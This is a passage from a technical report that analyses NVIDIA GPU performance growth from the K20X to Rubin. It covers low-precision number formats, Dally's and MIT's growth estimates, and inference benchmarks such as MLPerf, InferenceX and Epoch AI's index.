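Training is a harder test of 4-bit formats because the rounding affects every step of learning. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training* describes an experiment in which NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Compared with a 16-bit format, the model's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The model needed 36% more data with MXFP4 to match its loss with NVFP4.

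Some developers now train models to use 4-bit weights from the start. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which store over 90% of their parameters in MXFP4. The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, fits on one 80 GB GPU. The H100 has 80 GB of memory but can't do FP4 arithmetic, so the format only saves memory on that chip. To use a newer GPU's peak FP4 performance, a model also needs 4-bit activations, the intermediate values that it multiplies by the weights.

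Attention, the step in which a language model weighs earlier tokens, is the hardest part to convert to FP4. The attention weights lie between 0 and 1, mostly near 0. Direct conversion gave a similarity of 93.3% to the exact weights. Stretching each row to fill the format's range before conversion raised the similarity to 99.5%. Huang and colleagues still consider attention riskier in FP4 than other multiplications.

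Even a small amount of FP16 work keeps a model well below the FP4 peak. If a model does 90% of its operations in dense FP4 and 10% in dense FP16, Rubin's average rate is at most:

**1 ÷ (0.9/35,000 + 0.1/4,000) = 19,700 TFLOPS**

This mixture would reach 56% of the FP4 peak on Rubin and 77% on the B200, whose FP16 peak is a larger fraction of its FP4 peak. Converting the activations to FP4 before each multiplication also takes time, unless the software does it as part of another step.

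Shorter weights also help when memory bandwidth limits performance. At 4.5 bits per weight and 22 TB/s, Rubin can read 39 trillion weights per second. That is enough for 78 trillion operations per second when it writes a reply for a single user, or 0.2% of its dense FP4 peak. The H100 could do about 6.7 trillion with FP8 weights. By this measure, performance grew 85% a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with 49% a year in the previous decade. With the 19.2 TB/s that NVIDIA now lists for Rubin in its 72-GPU rack, growth would be 79% a year.

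### A growing share of the chip for short formats

Until the B300, halving the number of bits per value usually doubled the Tensor Core peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300 broke this pattern, with about 14,000 TFLOPS in FP4 and only 4,500 in FP8. NVIDIA's current FP4 figure, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* also gives, is 13,500 TFLOPS, exactly three times the FP8 figure.

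The B300's dense FP4 peak is 50% above the B200's, although both chips have 208 billion transistors and use the same manufacturing process. NVIDIA achieved this partly by cutting INT8 and FP64 performance. Dense INT8 fell from 4,500 to about 190 TOPS, less than a third of the A100's 624, and FP64 fell to almost nothing. The sparse FP4 peak did not change, so a chart of sparse peaks would not show the improvement.

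Rubin continued in this direction. Its FP8 and FP4 peaks are 3.9 times the B200's, but its FP16 peak is only 1.8 times as high, and its INT8 peak is just 250 TOPS. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, Rubin has 224 SMs, and its Tensor Cores process twice as much of each matrix per step. The full Blackwell Ultra design has 160 SMs. The increase in SMs therefore explains most of the FP16 gain, and NVIDIA probably doubled the work per step only for shorter formats.

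Measuring a single format no longer avoids the effect of these choices. From the A100 to Rubin, dense INT8 performance fell 14% a year, while dense FP16 performance rose 53% a year. For a user who moved from INT8 to FP8, performance rose 74% a year.

### Two dies and more power

The H100's die was already close to the maximum printable size, so NVIDIA added silicon in Blackwell by joining two dies of about that size. The link between them carries 10 TB/s, more than the package's memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

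Earlier NVIDIA cards with two dies, such as the K80, connected them through a much slower link on the circuit board, whereas Blackwell's dies share a cache. A single die twice the size would also be more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. NVIDIA already allows for defects by including spare circuits. For example, the full H100 design has 18,432 CUDA cores, of which 16,896 are active in the fastest version.

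Most of the B200's FP16 gain came from adding a second die. Its dense peak is 2.3 times the H100's, but the increase per die is only 14% over two years, or 7% a year. Both chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm technology, so NVIDIA could add few transistors per die. Each B200 die also has less power, 500 watts compared with the H100's 700. FP16 performance per watt is therefore 1.6 times the H100's, with almost none of the gain coming from a new manufacturing process.

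From the B200 to Rubin, the number of dies stayed the same, power rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, and dense FP4 performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. More power and better efficiency thus contributed about equally to the gain in FP4 performance. By these figures, FP16 performance per watt did not improve, although Rubin may use less than its full power in that format.

### The 5,000-fold gain

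In November 2024, Dally extended his series showing a thousandfold gain to Blackwell. Performance rose about 5,000-fold, or 104% a year, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 in 2024. The table compares his breakdown of this gain with the one he had given for the H100.

| Source | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the gain to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
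| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Die size | not counted | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

By this account, FP4 doubled peak inference performance over the last two years, the second die doubled it again, and the manufacturing process added a further factor of 1.2. Complex instructions and sparsity added nothing further, as expected from Dally and colleagues' argument about one-time gains.

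Dally counts the move from 8 to 4 bits as a doubling, although he said in his 2026 talk that it reduces the energy of an operation by almost a factor of 4. Using a factor of 4 would have raised the formats' contribution to 64 and the total to 9,600, well above the actual gain. The factors therefore roughly divide up a known total and are not independent measurements.

He also acknowledged that counting two dies as one GPU was a kind of cheating and that the real figure was 2,500-fold, which is 92% a year. His slides say efficiency improved 1,250-fold, which assumes that power rose fourfold. The version of the B200 that reaches 20,000 TFLOPS uses up to 1,200 watts, about five times as much as the K20X, so efficiency improved by closer to 1,000-fold, or 78% a year.

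### Testing the 2021 forecast

The next table shows growth from the A100, the newest chip when Dally and colleagues made their forecast. The B200 figures are for the 1,000-watt version. The rows marked "INT8 to FP4" use INT8 on the A100 and FP4 on the other two chips, and the 8-bit row uses INT8 on the A100 and FP8 on the others. The A100 could also run INT4 at twice its INT8 rate, but little software supported it. Starting from INT4 would lower annual growth in dense performance through 2026 from 96% to 74%.

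| Measure | A100 (2020) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Annual growth, 2020–2024 | Annual growth, 2020–2026 | Annual growth, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 to FP4, sparse (TFLOPS or TOPS) | 1,248 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 95% | 85% | 67% |
| INT8 to FP4, dense | 624 | 9,000 | 35,000 | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| INT8 to FP4, dense, per die | 624 | 4,500 | 17,500 | 64% | 74% | 97% |
| INT8 to FP4, dense, per watt | 1.6 | 9 | 15–19 | 55% | 46–52% | 30–47% |
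| 8-bit, dense | 624 | 4,500 | 17,500 | 64% | 74% | 97% |
| FP16, dense | 312 | 2,250 | 4,000 | 64% | 53% | 33% |
| FP16, dense, per die | 312 | 1,125 | 2,000 | 38% | 36% | 33% |
| FP16, dense, per watt | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.7–2.2 | 30% | 14–19% | −12% to −1% |

If the faster B200's 20,000 TFLOPS is used, the growth rate to 2024 in the first row becomes 100%. For dense FP16, Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments* lists a total for a 72-GPU rack that works out to 2,500 TFLOPS per GPU. Using that figure would raise growth from 64% to 68%.

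Dense performance grew 96% a year over the three generations after the A100, including the gain from moving from INT8 to FP4, so the forecast of annual doubling was nearly right for the packages NVIDIA sells. But every GPU in Dally and colleagues' series had a single die, so performance per die is the fairer comparison. Dense performance per die grew 88% a year from 2012 to 2020 and has grown 74% a year since then, still about twice the 35% a year they expected in the long run.

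Rubin is the first real test of how fast peak performance grows without a shorter number format. NVIDIA kept FP4 and two dies, and the dense peak still nearly doubled each year. If that continued for several generations, it would refute the idea that growth falls to 35% once designers stop shortening the format.

One generation is not enough to settle the matter, because part of the gain will be hard to repeat. NVIDIA raised the power limit sharply and improved FP8 and FP4 performance much more than FP16. It can do both again, but cooling limits how far it can raise power, and further FP8 and FP4 gains become less useful as the remaining FP16 work takes up more of a program's time.

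FP16 performance per die grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2024. Growth per GPU fell from 64% a year to 33%, which looks more like the predicted slowdown, but the earlier rate includes the gain from adding a second die, and NVIDIA's preference for shorter formats lowered the later rate.

### The objection to mixing formats

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that such comparisons exaggerate progress. They examined the version of Huang's law that NVIDIA presented at Computex 2024, which starts with the P100's 19 TFLOPS of FP16 in 2016 and ends with the B200's 20,000 TFLOPS of sparse FP4 in 2024. That thousandfold gain is about 138% a year, 65 percentage points more than the fastest growth they found in any single number format.

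They object to the mixture of formats and also point out that the series includes only five GPUs or architectures. The table shows how much the formats matter by changing only what the final figure counts. It uses the faster version of the B200.

| Final figure | Peak (TFLOPS) | Annual growth from the P100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 20,000 | 139% |
| FP16, sparse | 5,000 | 101% |
| FP16, dense | 2,500 | 84% |
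| FP16, dense, per die | 1,250 | 69% |

Changing from FP4 to FP16 removes 38 points of the 65-point difference. Most of the rest comes from the choice of years and chips, because the series begins just before Tensor Cores brought a large one-time gain. The objection to mixing formats is correct, but mixing formats explains only part of the difference.

Tests of NVFP4 support the argument that a series that mixes number formats suits inference users who care only about a model's answers. If a model's scores in FP4 are within 1% of its earlier results, a chip that runs it four times as fast in FP4 as in FP16 is four times as useful for that model. The argument is weaker for models that do part of their work in longer formats, and it doesn't apply to scientific programs that need FP64.

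It also does not show that the gain can continue. Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1 bit. If each halving doubled peak performance, the total gain would be a factor of 4. Combined with 35% annual growth from other sources, that would sustain yearly doubling for only about three and a half years.

Dally expects to go well below four bits per value and says arithmetic coding, a compression method, can average less than one. This would reduce the energy and time needed to move data, but the chip would still have to decode the values before multiplying them. He agrees that the step after FP4 will be harder than the one from FP32 to FP16, but still sees room for "a bunch of doublings".

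Chips can also store numbers as logarithms, which lets them multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms. Addition is harder in this form, but a chip can postpone most of the conversion until it has added thousands of products. According to Dally, logarithms would also reduce the worst rounding error from 13% to 9%. Logarithmic formats are not widely used because floating-point numbers are almost as accurate and much more familiar.

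### Whether smaller transistors can sustain 35%

At constant power, smaller transistors alone have increased performance by much less than 35% a year. Dally's factor of 3 over twelve years equals 10% a year. NVIDIA stayed on 5 nm-class processes from 2022 until Rubin moved to 3 nm in 2026. By TSMC's figures, that move reduces energy per operation by about 30%, which allows a performance gain of 9% a year over the four years.

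FP16 performance per die grew 36% a year from the A100 to Rubin, but power per die rose from 400 watts to between 900 and 1,150. The added power accounts for growth of 14–19% a year, and improved efficiency, including any design improvements, accounts for a similar amount. To maintain 35% annual growth with the same improvement in efficiency, NVIDIA would have to double the power per die every four to five years.

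Better designs could close some of the gap. Dally's 2024 slides describe an experimental 5 nm NVIDIA chip that performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt when half of its inputs were zero. Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 15 to 19 trillion per watt, on a newer process. Dally estimated that better number formats, sparsity and data movement could improve efficiency another tenfold.

The experimental chip reached this efficiency at 0.46 volts. Its clock ran at about 152 MHz, assuming the lowest listed clock rate corresponds to the lowest voltage. At that rate, its 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle on 0.153 mm² amount to about 2 trillion operations per second per square millimeter. Matching the throughput of one Rubin die would then take about 8,600 mm² of silicon, around ten times the area of the largest printable die. A commercial GPU would have to run much faster and give up part of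 the energy saving.

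## Inference throughput measured on real models, 2019 to 2026

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, has included inference tests since 2019. On most of its models, each NVIDIA generation has improved on the last by slightly less than the peak figures imply. The gains are much larger for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and keeps a long record of them. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that a GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra in 72-GPU racks, has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for such work. Its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. Memory and the links between GPUs account for much of the difference.

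### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass, so the GPU can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. During decoding, it generates the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. The GPU must read the weights again for each new token, and also the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

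Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decoding. As with simulations, speed is at most the lower of peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth × operations per byte, a limit engineers call the roofline rule.

The H100 has a dense FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so a program must perform at least 591 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach the peak. With 8-bit weights, processing a 1,000-token prompt allows 2,000 operations per byte, which is enough, but generating text for a single user allows only 2.

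A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each has 70 GB of weights. The GPU has to read all of them for each new token, so an H100, with a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second, can generate at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, tokens per second for one user. The table doesn't account for the KV cache or whether the model fits in memory.

| GPU | Dense FP8 peak (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Most tokens per second, one user |
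|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 69 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 114 |

The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but can generate tokens 43% faster. Rubin's limit would be 274 tokens per second with the 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth that NVIDIA lists for the rack version, so the limit on generation speed grew 55% a year from the H100 to Rubin. An H100 can process a prompt at up to 14,000 tokens per second, about 300 times as fast as it can generate text.

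Speculative decoding can exceed these limits. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. If each pass produces three tokens on average, the H100's limit rises from 48 to 144 tokens per second, ignoring the time the small model takes.

### Serving many users at once

A GPU can read the weights once for several users, but each user adds a separate KV cache, which the GPU has to store and read for every token it generates. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, needs about 0.16 MB per token of context with an 8-bit KV cache, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB.

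The next table applies the roofline rule to this model. The last row for each GPU shows the largest number of users whose conversations fit in its memory.

| GPU | Memory (GB) | Users | Data read per token (GB) | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 7 | 79 | 42 | 300 |
| H200 | 141 | 1 | 71 | 67 | 67 |
| H200 | 141 | 8 | 80 | 60 | 480 |
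| H200 | 141 | 54 | 141 | 34 | 1,840 |
| B200 | 180 | 83 | 179 | 45 | 3,710 |

On the H200, going from 1 user to 54 halves each user's speed but raises total throughput 27-fold. When each GPU serves as many users as its memory allows, the H200's total throughput is six times the H100's. Its bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, but it has 71 GB of memory left for conversations after loading the weights, while the H100 has 10 GB.

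Even the full B200 does only about 520 trillion operations per second, or 12% of its dense FP8 peak. Shorter conversations would let it serve more users and come closer to the peak, while longer ones, such as those of coding agents, would do the opposite.

### MLPerf results by generation

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs MLPerf and publishes inference results about twice a year. In the main division, every company must run the same model at a required accuracy but can write its own software. The "offline" test supplies all requests at once, while the "server" test sends them at random intervals and limits the response time.

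MLCommons replaces models as they become outdated, so no language model was used for the whole period since 2019. The table instead compares pairs of GPUs on the same model. The 2022 and 2024 results come from NVIDIA's announcements at the time. For 2025, NVIDIA reported that racks of GB300 GPUs ran DeepSeek-R1 up to 45% faster than racks of GB200, the equivalent Blackwell GPU.

| GPUs | Round | Model | Measured gain per GPU | Gain in dense peak | Gain in bandwidth |
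|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 2022 | BERT, strict accuracy | up to 4.5× | 6.3× (FP16 to FP8) | 1.7× |
| H100 to H200 | March 2024 | Llama 2 70B | up to 1.45× | none | 1.4× |
| H100 to B200 | August 2024 | Llama 2 70B | up to 4× | 4.5× (FP8 to FP4) | 2.4× |
| GB200 to GB300 | September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | up to 1.45× | 1.5× | none |
| GB300 to Rubin | September 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.95× | 2.3× | 2.4× |

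The H200's gain over the H100 must come from memory, since the two have the same arithmetic speed. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200, so its gain comes from faster FP4 arithmetic, more memory, or both.

The Rubin result is the least certain. The 95% improvement comes from *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, and apparently applies to DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a gain of up to 3.7 times from the same round but doesn't name the model. Both figures could be correct if NVIDIA chose its best result.

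Multiplying the gains at each step from the A100 through the H100, B200 and GB300 to Rubin gives a total of about 51 times over six years, or 93% a year. Using NVIDIA's figure of 3.7 times for the last step raises the total to 97 times, or 114% a year. The dense peak in the formats used, from FP16 on the A100 to FP4 on Rubin, rose 112 times, or 120% a year. Measured MLPerf performance has therefore grown almost as fast as the peaks, at least on the results NVIDIA chose to publicize. Both increases include the gain from shorter formats.

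Comparisons between companies are harder. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel submitted results for different models and system sizes in April 2026, and that each emphasized those that favored it.

### Software gains on unchanged chips

Two chips' results in the same MLPerf round differ mostly because of hardware, while one chip's results change between rounds because of software. NVIDIA reported that software multiplied the throughput of its GB300 racks by up to 2.7 between September 2025 and April 2026. By September 2026, software had multiplied it by up to another 1.6. If both gains applied to the same model, throughput would have risen 4.3-fold in a year, more than the gain from replacing a GB300 with Rubin. These are again best cases, and most users probably gained less.

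Throughput had plenty of room to improve in April 2026, when NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GB300 GPUs at 2.49 million tokens per second, or about 8,600 per GPU. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. Each GPU therefore did about 640 trillion operations per second, or 4% of its dense FP4 peak. This excludes the operations used for attention and for processing prompts.

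Counting software gains as hardware gains can make a new chip look much better than it is. If software improvements made the old chip 4.3 times as fast in its first year, and the new chip is 1.95 times as fast as the improved old one, then the new chip is 8.4 times as fast as the old chip was in its first results. But software for a new chip is immature, so comparing the two chips in the same round can understate how fast the new hardware will eventually be.

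Much of the software improvement comes from avoiding repeated work. At each step, an agent sends the model almost the same record, with a little added at the end. If the GPU still has the KV cache for the old part, it needs to process only the new part. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test of the model MiniMax M3 on GB200 GPUs in which each GPU held its own part of the cache. The software often sent a conversation to the wrong GPU, so it found only 29% of the context in the cache when 96% was possible. With slightly more users, this arrangement had 0.6 times the throughput of a simpler one in which the GPUs worked on every conversation together.

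Adding storage for old context can also raise throughput. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at a time for eight hours on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Without additional storage, 60% of prefill work recalculated context that the system had already processed. Adding shared flash storage multiplied output per GPU by 3.7 and raised the share of successful requests that produced a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. The test kept the same GPUs but added other hardware as well as software, and WEKA sells this kind of storage.

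Other software reduces delays inside the GPU. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, while memory latency, the wait for the first byte, has not improved. TileRT runs all the steps of decoding as one continuous program, so calculation, memory access and communication overlap. On a single B200 server, it generated up to 500 tokens per second per user with the GLM-5 model, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with conventional software.

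### How InferenceX works

MLPerf's rounds are too infrequent to track software that changes every week. The research company SemiAnalysis created InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, to test chips continuously. According to *About InferenceX*, the tests originally ran every night but now run whenever the software or settings change. The code and results are public, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat a test.

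One group of tests uses prompts and replies of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which imitates coding agents. Quilici and colleagues built it from 393 recordings of their company's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They replaced the text but kept the length of each message, the pauses, the passages shared between requests, and the points at which an agent starts other agents to work on parts of the task. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

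AgentX is a more realistic test of coding agents than fixed prompts, but all of its original recordings came from one company. SemiAnalysis says the benchmark is independent of chip vendors. NVIDIA maintains AIPerf, the public software that replays the recordings, and engineers from NVIDIA and AMD have contributed to the project.

### Speed per user and throughput per GPU

InferenceX plots each system as a curve instead of giving it one score. One axis shows the speed each user gets, in tokens per second, and the other shows throughput per GPU. An operator can move along the curve by serving more or fewer users at once.

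MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that MLCommons introduced in November 2026, also reports such curves. Nexithon Technologies gives two of the benchmark's results for Rubin systems. With five requests at a time, each user got 161 tokens per second and the system produced 804 in total. With 1,536 requests at a time, each user got 32 and the system produced 48,929. In the busier case, 10% of requests waited more than nine seconds for the first token, which is acceptable for overnight work but not for a conversation.

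Requiring a minimum speed per user can greatly change how two chips compare. The table shows how many users each GPU could serve at different minimum speeds, again using the 70-billion-parameter model with 8,000-token conversations.

| Minimum speed per user (tokens per second) | Users on an H200 | Users on a B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54 | 83 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 38 | 83 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 7 | 48 | 6.9 |
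| 68 | 0 | 36 | no limit |

The B200 has 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth in every row. Its advantage grows as the minimum speed rises because the H200 is approaching the highest speed it can reach even for one user. A vendor could therefore advertise almost any ratio by choosing the minimum speed.

### Results from Hopper to Rubin

Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 using FP4 had 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. That is growth of 129% a year over the three years between the chips. The H200 did fairly well on DeepSeek V4 Pro with few users, and its performance per dollar was competitive with the B200's under one widely used serving program. It fell behind with many users because it ran out of memory for their conversations.

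The B300 also has about 50% more memory than the B200. A model's weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all of the extra memory can hold context. In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight B300s could cache about 43 million tokens of context, almost twice the 22 million on eight B200s. With 384 sessions running, the B300s read 91% of the context they needed from GPU memory. The B200s read 73% from GPU memory with about half as many sessions, and had to fetch much of the rest from the server's slower main memory.

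Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported early results in July from engineering samples of Rubin. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 had 5.4 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 rack and 5 times the throughput per dollar. Dense FP4 peak performance per watt only about doubled from the GB200 to Rubin. Rubin's throughput lead was even larger over the GB200's first results from 2025, before a year of software improvements.

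NVIDIA has published a much larger figure. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin racks had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agent tasks in NVIDIA's own tests with AgentX. The GB300 is faster than the GB200, so the higher ratio must come from the workload, the software or the chosen speed.

NVIDIA's MLPerf Endpoints results show the effect of the chosen speed more clearly. NVIDIA (2026) compared the two chips on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The Rubin results were provisional. The figures per GPU and per kilowatt are derived from the published totals.

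| | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 | |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 | |
| Average speed per user (tokens per second) | 56 | 50 | |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 | |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |
| Power (kW) | 60 | 101 | |
| Tokens per second per kW | 37 | 410 | 11 |

The GB300 system handled only one request per GPU, so it was probably close to the highest speed it could sustain with this model. If the minimum speed had been set lower, it could have served more users, and Rubin's advantage would have been smaller. NVIDIA gives 5 to 10 times the throughput per kilowatt across three models. Even 5 times is well above the gain in peak performance per watt.

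Another benchmark shows a similar jump from Hopper to Blackwell. AgentPerf, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting set targets for speed and time to first token. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU on a GB300 rack and 1.4 on the H200, a ratio of 41. The ratio per megawatt was 24. The H200 could barely meet the targets, so the result is useful to a buyer who needs to meet them but exaggerates the general improvement in hardware.

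### Why racks of 72 GPUs do better than their peaks suggest

NVIDIA sells Blackwell Ultra in servers that link eight GPUs and in racks that link 72. The rack version's dense FP4 peak per GPU is only 11% higher than the server version's, but Nexithon Technologies reports that, in Epoch AI's model, the rack version has about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU on agent tasks.

Part of the reason is that linked GPUs can share one copy of the weights. A single H100 holding the 70-billion-parameter model has room for seven conversations and can produce at most about 300 tokens per second. If two H100s each hold half of the weights, they have 90 GB left, which is enough for 68 conversations. If communication between them took no time, they could produce up to 2,860 tokens per second, or 1,430 each, almost five times the limit for a single H100.

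Kimi K3 has the same problem on a larger scale. Its weights need at least 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and a server with eight B200s has 1,440 GB in total. The server also needs memory for scale factors and context, and Quilici and colleagues report that the model doesn't fit.

Many large models also benefit from racks because they are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many groups of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 in most layers and chooses 8 for each token. Suppose every GPU serves 64 users:

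| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 512 | 4,096 |
| Experts per GPU in each layer | 32 | 4 |
| Average tokens per expert | 16 | 128 |

Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, because 32 × 16 and 4 × 128 are both 512. But with 64 GPUs, each GPU reads only an eighth as many expert weights and uses each weight for eight times as many tokens. This saves memory bandwidth and leaves more memory for context.

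Spreading experts across GPUs adds communication, since each token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. SemiAnalysis lists 900 GB/s for the links between GPUs in a GB200 rack. A B300's connection to other servers carries 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s. Experts can therefore be spread across separate servers, but communication takes much longer than within a rack.

Ordinary servers can have higher throughput per dollar than racks. Quilici and colleagues found this for the B200 and B300 on MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters. The model fits on a few GPUs, and the available software did not yet spread it efficiently over many, so customers paid for the rack's faster links without getting much use out of them. The program that assigns requests to GPUs could also become a bottleneck in a rack.

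### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to compare chips on agent tasks. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. It models the same workload on every chip and expresses the result as a number of GB300s.

The estimated 25-fold gain from the H100 to the GB300 over three years averages 192% a year, compared with 36% a year for peak 8-bit throughput. Dividing 25 by the rack's 1.9-fold advantage gives a gain of about 13-fold for a B300 in an eight-GPU server. InferenceX measured a 12-fold gain between the same chips on Qwen3.5, which is broadly consistent, although that gain is per dollar rather than per chip.

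The index is a modeled estimate that depends on assumptions about software and the speed users need. It also measures the H100 on tasks that became common years after its release. Developers in 2022 chose smaller models and shorter prompts partly because those suited the available chips, and a workload from that time would show a smaller improvement.

Epoch AI has also combined the index with chip sales to estimate how fast total capacity is growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that capacity for agent tasks grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the effect of companies buying more chips, so neither is a growth rate for a single GPU. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power rose 1.8-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as newer chips with better memory and links made up more of the total.

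Growth in total computing power can come mostly from shipping more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was only about 20% more powerful.

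## Independent estimates of the growth rates

Independent estimates of growth in 16-bit performance range from 36% to 62% a year, mainly because they treat Tensor Cores differently. A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) puts Tensor Core figures in the same series as ordinary arithmetic, so its 62% includes a large jump when NVIDIA introduced those units in 2017. Epoch AI tracks the two separately and finds 36%. In the eight years after the jump, peak dense FP16 performance of NVIDIA's best GPU grew 44% a year, while performance per watt and per dollar each grew less than 30% a year.

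### Studies from 2019 to 2023

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) collected specifications for 4,031 processors released since 2000, including 1,929 GPUs. GPU performance per watt doubled every three to four years, or grew 19–26% a year. The researchers calculated peak performance from base clocks because a chip cannot run continuously at its boost clock.

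They named rising clock rates as the most important cause of GPU progress, but they compared clocks only with power and die size, not with the number of arithmetic units. Clock rates tripled, while the FP32 peak of the best GPUs rose about 46-fold between 2007 and 2019, so most of the gain must have come from additional units.

In its 2022 study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI also looked separately at the 26 that researchers used for machine learning. Their FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, compared with 2.46 years for all 470. Epoch suspected the rate was faster because laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time. With so few chips, the doubling time could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years, so the difference may also have been due to chance.

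In Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 AI chips, memory bandwidth took about four years to double, compared with 2.3 years for FP32 performance. Epoch gave no growth rate for FP16 on Tensor Cores because it had figures for only eight such chips.

### The MIT data and method

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, the chips most companies use for AI. Their dataset has 102 of them, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They took specifications from NVIDIA's documents where possible and otherwise from online databases. Because NVIDIA publishes less detail about its recent chips, they worked out some Blackwell figures from the specifications of multi-GPU servers.

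Their straight-line fit to the logarithm of dense FP16 performance has a slope of about 0.484 a year, which gives annual growth of 62% and a doubling time of 1.43 years. They fitted each measure for all 102 GPUs and again for the best GPU of each year. They chose the best by averaging each chip's FP16, FP32 and FP64 peaks, considering only chips with a known price. The table gives the annual growth rates.

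| Measure | All GPUs | Best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 62% | 69% |
| FP16, sparse | 73% | |
| FP32, dense | 51% | 58% |
| FP64, GPUs with many FP64 units | 40% | 41% |
| FP64, GPUs with few FP64 units | 20% | |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |
| TDP | 5% | 9% |

The best GPUs improved faster than GPUs overall, but their prices and power limits also rose faster. Launch prices in the dataset range from $1,300 to $55,000.

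Some of these trends fit the data much better than others. Across all the GPUs, release date explains 91% of the variation in the logarithm of FP16 performance, but only 54% of the variation in price and 16% in TDP. NVIDIA sells low-power and high-power cards in every generation, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have power limits between 200 and 300 watts. The 5% trend in TDP is therefore a poor guide to flagships, whose limit rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

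The full dataset also gives more weight to generations with many models. It has at least 14 Kepler models but only four from Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Several of the Kepler models are nearly identical, so they add less evidence than the same number of separate designs would. The study's margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. The series with one GPU per year avoids this problem but has only 18 data points.

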